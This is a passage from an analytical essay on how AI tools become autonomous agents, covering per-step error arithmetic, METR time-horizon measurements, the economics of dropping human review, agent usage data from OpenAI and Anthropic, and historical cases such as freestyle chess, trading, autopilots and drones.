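The wait between a first loop and a useful product was much longer. For coding, it was about 23 months, from Auto-GPT to Claude Code, or 12 if the startup Cognition's coding agent Devin was already useful when the company announced it in March 2024. For shopping and other browser tasks, the wait was 43 months, from Shameem's demonstration to Operator, and the products were still clumsy after that. When ChatGPT gained an agent mode in July 2025, a reviewer for Android Authority sent it to Walmart's website to buy the ingredients for a homemade pizza and found it "a lot like a toddler struggling to walk at times".

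Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps. Then the chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
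| 99.9% | 98% | about 690 |

Someone using the model as a tool would barely notice the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy, because they read each suggestion anyway and discard the bad ones, whether that is one in twenty or one in a hundred. In an unattended loop, the same difference raises the system's success rate from just over one in three to four in five. A model can therefore be an excellent tool for years before it is a tolerable agent, even if everybody wants the agent and the loop is already written.

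GPT-3 was far below the top row of the table in some kinds of work. A July 2020 blog post quoted by swyx put its success rate at generating snippets of web-page code at 30–40%, and called this "patently unsuitable for a production application". A tool with that success rate can still be useful if the user doesn't mind trying three times. But a loop in which each step succeeded 35% of the time would complete three steps in a row about 4% of the time.

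When errors are rare, the number of steps in the last column is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent finishes half the time. A four-point gain in per-step accuracy, from 95% to 99%, makes the feasible task five times as long.

The arithmetic's largest omission is recovery from errors. If a command fails, the loop sends the error message back to the model, which can return a different command. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs four out of five of those errors before they do damage has an effective error rate of 1%, so it finishes 20 steps 82% of the time. If a program can check the final result, the agent can also start again from scratch after a failure. When each attempt has a 36% chance of success, three independent attempts give a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. Software is well suited to both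 methods because tests catch many mistakes and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, while a purchase or a sent email is harder to undo.

The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that errors make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, describes experiments in which models that answer without first writing out their reasoning made more mistakes per step once their earlier mistakes were in the text. Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, stayed fairly accurate even at turn 100. The paper also warns that asking a model to reconsider can turn right answers into wrong ones. Real steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent does nineteen steps almost perfectly but fails the twentieth every time, its average accuracy across the steps hides that failure.

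### METR's time horizons

METR measures the combined result of all this without counting steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon may take only five minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

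*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, estimates GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Auto-GPT users gave GPT-4 projects that would take a person days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code, had a horizon of about 55 minutes. The loop had hardly changed in those two years, but the model inside it could handle tasks very roughly fourteen times as long. It could also take in much more text at once, so programmers no longer had to cut a web page into pieces.

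People therefore spent most of the 23 months between Auto-GPT and Claude Code waiting for models to become capable enough, rather than holding back from using a working agent. The delay is weak evidence against Tallinn, who assumed a predictor that already worked, and no evidence that caution kept people from turning one into an agent.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. The first two correspond to the error rate per step and the share of errors repaired in the arithmetic above. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is a likely cause of both improvements.

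| Model | Time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | revised set of 228 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 55 minutes | original set of about 170 |
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes | original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes | original set |
| Best public models (November 2026) | up to 27 hours | new, harder tasks with checkable answers |

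The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with David Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper. The figure for November 2026 comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Estimates of the pace have risen along with the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, put the rate at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same rate in November. If the simple arithmetic held, the effective error rate would be halving every 3.6 months.

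METR changed the tasks, so the rows of the table don't form a single series. A doubling time is only meaningful when both measurements use the same tasks. Going from 55 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 looks like a doubling every 4.1 months, which someone could mistake for a slowdown.

The individual horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than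 they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

A success rate of 50% is also far too low for most unattended work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success at about 20 minutes, a little over a third of its 50% horizon. This is close to the prediction of Toby Ord's half-life model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would likewise imply a horizon of nearly 9 hours at 80% success but only about 23 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable because it extrapolates a simple curve a long way, but it illustrates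 how an agent can often complete a day's work and still need someone to check it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are far shorter in real work. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use, Naam calculates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated to METR's scale are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios compare company data with estimates converted from a different index of model ability, so they don't directly test METR's measurements. Shorter horizons in real work are believable, because real projects are messier than test tasks and often have vague goals.

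METR's update also suggests that models are weaker at work that nobody can score automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer can put a model in a loop for this sort of work as easily as for fixing bugs, but models may not be capable enough to do it yet.

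## Removing human approval to save time and money

Even when a model can finish a job in an execution loop, a person may still approve what it does. The economic argument for agentization is that approval takes time and money, so people will stop requiring it once the benefit is too small to justify them. Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Gwern all made some version of this argument, but their versions imply different thresholds for how good the AI has to be before people stop requiring approval.

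### Costly advice, idle machines and inferior agents

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that software in general acts alone more often than not, because human advice is "either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". Factory robots, he noted, do the work themselves instead of using blinking lights on a bracelet to suggest to a worker how to move. He thought people overlook such cases because they only notice the small part of software that interacts with them. He said programs rely on human help mainly "where AIs can't yet do something humans do", as when a theorem prover follows a route suggested by a mathematician.

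Tallinn's version of the argument, in his published emails with Karnofsky, is about competition. In May 2011 he asked whether several groups with rival Google Maps AGIs would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time each system spent idle, for example while it waited for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed but didn't find this very relevant, because he expected the first group to switch one on to win outright, without a long period of rivalry in which idle time would matter. Events have been closer to Tallinn's assumption of rival groups, since several companies now sell models of similar ability.

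Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* goes furthest, arguing that a company may replace the human in the loop with an AI "inferior in many other respects" if it is cheaper or faster. Gwern also argues that human review may become harmful. People who no longer practise a skill lose it and eventually introduce more mistakes than they correct, so their review isn't worth having even for free. Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

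Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters, and failures that could hit many systems at once (such as hackers taking over a fleet of drones) "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although "the pressure will always be there". He doesn't say how strong that pressure is, so this part of the essay is hard to test: almost any delay in converting tool AIs into agents would be compatible with it.

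Rohin Shah accepted the economic argument in 2019 but drew a narrower conclusion. People have goals and want AI to help achieve them, so the person and the AI together should behave like something that pursues a goal, but the AI alone need not. A person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan and act for that day but no further. Shah thought people would probably hand over most decisions to an AI much more intelligent than they are. But in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), he said this was "not set in stone" and suggested looking for other designs that would be equally efficient. If Shah is right, economic pressure should lead people to stop carrying out the work well before they stop choosing what work to do.

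### How much a reviewer slows things down

Gwern's point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes one hour, people account for a share *h* of that hour, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The job now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* hours, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

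However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, as in Gwern's example of a trading firm, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed. If the person accounts for 5%, the limit is twentyfold.

The human share doesn't stay fixed, though. It grows as the AI gets faster. Take an hour of work that needs five minutes of review afterwards:

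| Time for the work | Time for review | Review's share of the total | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% | 1.08 times |
| 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 45% | 1.8 times |
| 36 seconds | 5 minutes | 89% | 9.3 times |

The reviewer is as quick in the last row as in the first, but dropping the review would save little time in the first row and would make the process nine times as fast in the last. This is probably the best reason to expect that pressure to remove human approval will grow over time, even if reviewers remain as useful as ever.

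The table assumes that the reviewer and the AI take turns on a single job. Someone with several agents can review one agent's work while the others continue. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among users of OpenAI's Codex, which now does office work as well as coding. The paper was written entirely by OpenAI staff and contractors, who had access to the company's usage data. In one week of June 2026, about 67% of users with company accounts never had two tasks running at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 11% stuck to one at a time, and nearly 29% had five or more running at some point.

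Running agents in parallel solves Tallinn's problem of idle time, but a reviewer still has to read everything. A reviewer who needs five minutes per job can approve at most 12 jobs an hour, however many agents are running.

### When review stops paying

Yudkowsky's rule becomes a formula once each part has a number. Let *e* be the share of jobs the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of reviewing one job. Review is worth paying for as long as

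*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each job, so *c* is $5. The reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error costs $200. Review then prevents an average of $10 in losses per job if the AI gets 10% of jobs wrong, but only $2 if it gets 2% wrong, which is less than the review costs. Review breaks even at an error rate of 5%.

This point depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error costs $20, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 50%, but if an error costs $20,000, the rate has to fall below 0.05%, or one job in two thousand. Being able to undo a mistake lowers *L* to the cost of undoing it. Automatic checks, such as software tests, lower *e* by catching errors before the reviewer sees them.

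Reviewers can also become less useful while the AI stays the same. If they get bored or lose practice and catch only a tenth of the errors, the break-even point in the $200 example rises from 5% to 25%. A company that measured how many errors its reviewers caught might therefore find that it should have stopped using them earlier or trained them better.

The formula assumes that the AI already does the work and asks only whether somebody should check it. Gwern's comparison is between an agent and a person who does the work with a tool. Suppose the person takes an hour, costing $60, and gets 2% of jobs wrong. The agent costs $3 per job. The table gives the average total cost per job, including errors, for three arrangements:

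| Agent's error rate | Person with a tool | Agent, with a person reviewing the result | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **$64** | $68 | $123 |
| 20% | $64 | **$28** | $43 |
| 4% | $64 | $12 | **$11** |

At an error rate of 20%, the unsupervised agent makes ten times as many mistakes as the person but still costs $21 less. It costs less than the person at any error rate below 30.5%. By Yudkowsky's rule, however, a reviewer is worth paying for until the agent's error rate falls to 5%. Gwern's condition is met first because the agent can be cheaper overall while still making more mistakes than the person.

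These invented numbers also produce a long middle stage, from 56% down to 5%, in which it is cheapest to have an agent do the work and a person check the result. The system is no longer a tool, because the agent takes many actions without approval, but a person still decides whether to accept what it produces. Neither Yudkowsky nor Gwern says much about this stage.

No one in the dispute converted the argument into months, so any pace is an inference. If error rates halve every 3.6 months, roughly the pace METR's latest doubling time implies, an agent's error rate would fall from 30.5% to 5% in about nine months, the gap between Gwern's trigger and Yudkowsky's in this example. If errors cost a hundred times as much, the rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.05%, which would take another two years. That estimate is optimistic, because the last rare errors may well be harder to remove than the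 first common ones.

The argument therefore implies that agents should take over work piece by piece, starting where errors do little harm and are easy to detect and undo. The same company could use the same model as an agent for sorting support tickets and as a tool for drafting contracts, without being inconsistent or timid. If agents took a long time to take over high-stakes work, it would mostly be because the capability date for that work came late. After that date the lag should be short, at least where competitors would gain from moving first.

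### Using AI and using agents

Surveys of firms and workers are a poor guide to any of this because they mostly ask about AI in general, not agents. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, which would include someone who asks a chatbot to rephrase an email every few months. Only 16% use it daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Profit doesn't measure the use of agents either, and it might not rise even if every company in an industry adopted them, since competition could pass the savings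 on to customers.

Far fewer people use agents than chatbots. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than a billion ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026, or very roughly one for every 200 ChatGPT users. About a fifth of those Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers.

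The study by Johnston and colleagues separates users by setting:

| | Share of users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of all text generated on Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Companies and other organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | nearly all | 99.8% |

The organizational figure in the first column was barely above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), so it reached 17% in about ten months.

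The second column measures text in tokens, the small pieces of words that models read and write, which makes agents look more widespread than they are. An agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot that answers a question. Heavy users also dominate the total. Among engineers in outside organizations, Codex generated 88% of the text, but for the average engineer the share was 27%. For legal staff the two figures were 18% and 2%. Depending on which figure they used, someone could truthfully report that engineers have mostly switched to agents or that most engineers haven't.

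Not all Codex use is agentic, either. Its users sometimes just ask questions, and ChatGPT sometimes browses the web or runs code. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60% of exchanges on Codex and 22% on ChatGPT involved at least one external tool. Johnston and colleagues consider even tool use an imperfect measure of agency.

OpenAI's own departments provide the most useful figures for estimating a lag. By January 2026, its engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the legal and recruiting departments had moved almost none. Those two departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within the following month, so agents went from almost none to most of their AI use in roughly four months.

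The economic argument would predict this at a company with as few obstacles as OpenAI. Its workers face no usage limits, know the models well, and received training as part of a company-wide push. Codex also improved during those four months, so workers may have spent part of that time waiting for a better agent. The figures describe how people used AI, not how much of the legal department's work agents did.

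Software came first, as the break-even formula suggests. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* similarly argues that this happened because a codebase supplies clear context and tests make the output easy to verify, whereas other office work often lacks a clear standard for checking the result. Since February 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers had grown 108-fold in legal work and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal figure is so large mainly because there were few legal users to begin with.

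### Delegation in Anthropic's data

Since early 2025, Anthropic has tracked how people and Claude divide work in a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. A classifier labels conversations "automated" when the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmented" when the user learns, refines the work or asks for feedback. If economic pressure were steadily reducing human involvement, the automated share should rise from one report to the next.

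On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, the automated share rose and then fell back. In the January report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) put it at 41% in January 2025. It had passed the augmented share by August, but by November it was behind again, at 45% against 52%. The share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and took the result rose from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%. Anthropic thought the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August figure had overstated its speed. In the next report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that augmented use had risen slightly again by February 2026.

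The flat share in chat is compatible with rapid agentization elsewhere, so the economic argument could still hold. The work that was easiest to delegate was leaving the chat service, with coding tasks moving to Claude Code and to the API, through which other programs send requests to the model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half on Claude.ai.

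The automated share of API traffic fell sharply by February 2026, possibly because Claude Code had come to supply much of that traffic. Claude Code splits a session into many small requests, and a programmer who keeps correcting the agent may look more collaborative than a script that processes invoices. If so, a shift towards agents could make the API data look less automated.

The classification measures how much the user and Claude go back and forth, so "automated" also doesn't mean that an agent acted. Asking Claude to translate a document counts as automated, even though the user decides what to do with the translation, as in Karnofsky's Google Maps example. Finding out who takes the actions requires data from the agents themselves.

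In June, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article on different products. The median conversation took 13 rounds of exchanges in the pooled data from chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Users also gave the AI more autonomy in Claude Code even when the model was the same, so capability alone can't explain the difference. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, but the product itself seems likely to matter too.

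Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. This split of decisions is close to the one Shah thought possible, in which people choose the work and the AI carries it out. The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic described as a substantial share of activity, so the human share of decisions across all sessions is presumably lower.

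The API data also offer slight evidence that the consequences of errors matter. Anthropic named two kinds of automated workflow whose share at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales outreach, including researching leads and drafting cold emails, where a bad result does little harm. The other was market trading, where the listed tasks were monitoring positions, proposing investments and informing traders. In trading, where errors are more serious, the AI apparently still did a good deal of advising.

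### Whether agents are good enough yet

Low agent use outside software could mean that organizations are slow to adopt agents or that the agents aren't good enough. The best evidence on the second possibility is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

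In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of these projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So for most of the period the usage data cover, agents failed at nearly all such projects. Clients who kept hiring people during 2025 had no agent worth switching to, so their choice didn't show much caution or inertia.

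However, an agent can save a client money even if it usually fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and running an agent and checking its work costs $20. Trying the agent first, and hiring the freelancer only if it fails, saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time. The client would lose an average of $15 per project at a 2.5% success rate and save about $63 at 41.3%. At these invented prices, agents passed the break-even point sometime during those 13 months for clients who can tell good work from bad.

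The conversion lag for much of this work has therefore only just begun, and existing data can't show whether it will be long. Requests are changing faster than results. Johnston and colleagues estimated that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This share includes users who sent only one such task, and it doesn't measure whether Codex succeeded.

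### Liability, integration and habit

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades, however fast the models improve, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. They argue that adoption will be slowest where mistakes endanger people. They also expect companies to keep people in control for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. This last argument uses the same reasoning as Yudkowsky's cost–benefit rule, but with more pessimistic estimates.

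The Codex data give them considerable support. Individuals, outside organizations and OpenAI's staff have access to much the same models, yet the share who use agents ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%. Johnston and colleagues infer that skills, management expectations, review processes and access to files matter a great deal, and Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organization is set up for it. The gap between companies is also widening. OpenAI found that in June 2026 its heaviest-using business customers generated 8.3 times as much text per active user as typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January.

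In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputed the slow timetable, partly because professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. This is a good argument about tools but a weaker one about agents. A doctor can ask ChatGPT about a diagnosis without the hospital's approval, but an agent can't order tests until someone authorizes its connection to the hospital's systems.

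Integration is a one-off cost, so its effect depends on how many jobs a company handles. In the earlier example, dropping review saves $1 per job when the agent's error rate is 4% and $4 when it is 1%. If connecting and testing an unsupervised agent costs $50,000, a company with 10,000 jobs a year would recover the money in five years at the higher error rate and 15 months at the lower one. A company with 500 jobs a year would need 25 years even at the lower rate, and would sensibly wait for a ready-made product. Integration costs therefore delay agents most at small companies and in unusual kinds of work.

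These costs may also be lower than for earlier technologies. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with electric motors, which brought large gains only after factories had rebuilt their floors around them, and note that trying a new digital workflow is relatively cheap. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments show how quickly the change can happen when management pushes for it, although few companies will push as hard as OpenAI, which sells the product.

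Habit is a less convincing explanation for human involvement. If people stayed involved mainly because they weren't used to delegating, experienced users should delegate more. But Anthropic found that Claude.ai users who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude and less likely to hand over a task outright. In Claude Code, by contrast, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt when the user appeared to be an expert in the task, compared with five for novices. Both patterns suggest that skilled users decide case by case where their involvement is worth the time. They aren't conclusive, since early adopters differ from later ones and people who disliked Claude have left.

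Liability is the obstacle most likely to last. Part of it belongs in the formula, because a possible lawsuit raises the cost of an error, so the error rate must be lower before removing review saves money. But some laws and contracts require a named person to approve a decision at any error rate, so the approval has to stay even when removing it would save money.

The pressure to save time and money can still remove most of the attention behind human approval. If 1% of jobs contain an error that costs $200, a reviewer who catches half of the errors saves an average of $1 per job, which pays for one minute of their time at $60 an hour. If the error rate is 0.1%, the savings pay for six seconds. Gwern describes something similar in the American drone program, where the workload was slowly turning human operators into "rubberstamps".

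## How long earlier tools took to become agents

Several writers supported the economic argument with examples of jobs that people had already handed over to machines or seemed about to. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions chess, high-frequency trading, airline autopilots, military drones and route planners, but gives a detailed timeline only for chess. In most of these cases, one can estimate how long people stayed involved after a machine matched them, and the estimates range from about one year to more than sixty.

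### Chess after Deep Blue

World champion Garry Kasparov narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997, after IBM had doubled its processing power. In 1998, he and other grandmasters began playing "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. Many people concluded that a human and a computer together, nicknamed a "centaur", would beat either one alone.

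In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used a chess program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were letting the program suggest moves and choosing among its suggestions. Around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. After that, people mostly prepared openings for the programs.

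The best test of this account is freestyle chess, in which entrants could use any mixture of people and chess programs ("engines"). According to a history by the player Ozymandias (2019), a sponsor from Abu Dhabi funded $132,000 in prizes for eight online tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, whose skill was in running the engines, won the first tournament with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters.

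An engine playing alone first won a qualifying event in March 2006. It ran on a single Pentium processor, according to Arno Nickel in *Freestyle tournament*. In June 2007 an engine called Mission Control, running on 32 processors, won another. Nickel (2007) noted in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten finalists had qualified that way.

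But human-led teams took the top places in the final three weeks later, and Mission Control came sixth. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) shows how one team beat it. The team steered the game into a sharp opening and played a fairly new move that wasn't in the engine's "book" of prepared openings. The engine kept playing quickly, but White's winning sacrifice was several moves away, too deep for it to find in the time it spent. A person who had studied the position in advance could see where the game was heading.

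The final wasn't a clean win for centaurs, though, because one of the teams that tied for second let its engine play alone in seven of its nine games.

The organizers then abolished automatic play. *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) explains that from the seventh tournament on, somebody had to enter every move by hand. The organizers had been considering this mainly because engines kept crashing and losing their connections. The person entering the moves could still just copy the engine's choices.

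Gwern's date of 2007 is therefore about right for when human errors became a serious handicap, but too early for when people stopped helping. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, put the point at which people stopped helping in 90-minute games at perhaps 2013 or 2014. People had already been useless for some time in games lasting a minute or less, but they still helped in games with a day per move.

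Results from a 30-player chess event in early 2014 allow a rough estimate of how much people added to engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs (people playing with engines) had scored 53.5 points out of 96 against engines playing alone. The centaurs had played White, which moves first, more often. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%. That is worth roughly 30 rating points, which two human opponents would hardly notice, and it could easily be luck over so few games.

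Centaurs also lost their advantage against an engine on good hardware. Two entrants ran a private engine on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, and it scored 50% in 30 games against centaurs. Centaurs had White in 20 of their 24 wins, which Nickel attributed to their better use of openings. This fits Gwern's claim that people had been reduced to preparing openings. A centaur team still won the tournament, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

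By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines playing alone was too small to matter. Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds of the last big sponsored event in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias and Steamhammer). The leading engine had 2600 and the best centaur 2589, and close to nine games in ten were drawn. Centaurs finished first and second, but by then Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias were discussing how to save the game from draws in *$20,000 ICUC*. Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but called the choice between them "more a question of style than one of strength".

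Computer analysis of the moves is less clear. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared freestyle games from 2005 to 2008 with games between engines of the same period. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the first choice of Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. On the average size of errors, they did slightly worse than break even. Both comparisons used Stockfish's evaluations, so a person got no credit for a good move that Stockfish underrated.

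People therefore kept contributing at these speeds for 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue. But Deep Blue was a single supercomputer that won one short match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings instead and puts only about 11 years between superhuman play and the best performance known in 2020. By that estimate, computers became superhuman in the late 2000s, and the lag was only five to ten years.

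Gwern gave a shorter estimate of "barely a decade" for chess and "a year at best" for Go, in a comment reposted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but lost one game through a misjudgement that a human partner might have caught. Gwern thought a partner would only have weakened its successor, which played Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017. The Go figure is an educated guess, because nobody seems to have run Go tournaments like the freestyle chess ones.

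Whether people could still improve on chess engines depended more on the time per move than on the year. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, already saw the human contribution shrinking. Yet a February 2016 post on the same mailing list, signed Tim, cited an interview with a correspondence player as evidence that people still helped when they had days to think. With that much time, a person can run several engines, find the lines where their results differ and have them search those lines more deeply.

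### Trading

Computers took over trading faster than they took over chess, despite efforts to keep humans involved. In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy connected a computer directly to a Nasdaq terminal. Nasdaq objected that its rules required traders to enter orders by keyboard, so Peterffy's engineers built a machine with rubber fingers to type the orders.

The best evidence for the capability date is an experiment that IBM researchers published in 2001. They had people trade against simple bidding programs in a simulated market, and the programs consistently made more money. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of all US share trading. That gives a lag of about nine years, or more than twenty if Peterffy's system counts as matching human traders.

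Part of the delay was the time exchanges took to replace trading floors and telephones with electronic orders. Once they had, a person who took even one second to approve a trade would have missed it. People still decided which strategies to run and how much money to risk, so agents took over trade execution more completely than investment decisions.

In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Gwern considers this unsurprising, because a firm in that business couldn't be profitable with many people in the loop. The regulator fined Knight for lacking adequate automatic limits on its orders, under a rule adopted in 2010, but didn't require firms to put people back in the loop.

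### Airliners and drones

Aviation is the strongest counterexample to the claim that tools become agents quickly. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, and in 1947 an American military transport plane took off, crossed the Atlantic and landed under automatic control. A British Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in June 1965. Airliners still carry two pilots in 2026, more than 61 years after that landing.

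Automation removed crew members other than pilots from the cockpit. A long-distance airliner around 1950 might have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but by the 1980s most new models needed only the two pilots. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two.

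Gwern argues that human error causes most airline accidents and that pilots may no longer make flying safer overall. The accident figures can't establish this, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot took over from a failing system and landed safely. Nobody knows how many of those flights would have crashed without a pilot.

The break-even rule for human review explains much of the delay. Suppose removing one pilot saves $250 per flight hour and a crash costs $1 billion. The change saves money overall only if it causes fewer than one extra crash per four million flight hours. Airliners crash so rarely that an airline would need years of data to detect an increase that small, and no regulator would let it remove the pilot to collect that data.

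Military drones have no agreed capability date. An unarmed American Global Hawk flew itself across the Pacific in 2001, so a machine could handle the flying by then, but armed forces publish little about how well machines choose whom to attack. Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, which is a practical reason to automate. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

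Speed also mattered for the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and can detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself. The crew decides when to switch it on, but a sailor who had to approve each shot would usually be too late. The conversion lag for that narrow job was close to zero.

### Cars that drive themselves

For driving, the relevant period starts with cars that could drive themselves, not with Google Maps. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 essay expected robot cars "in a few years" and pointed out that they would clearly be agents, since a passenger would just tell them where to go. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in one within five years.

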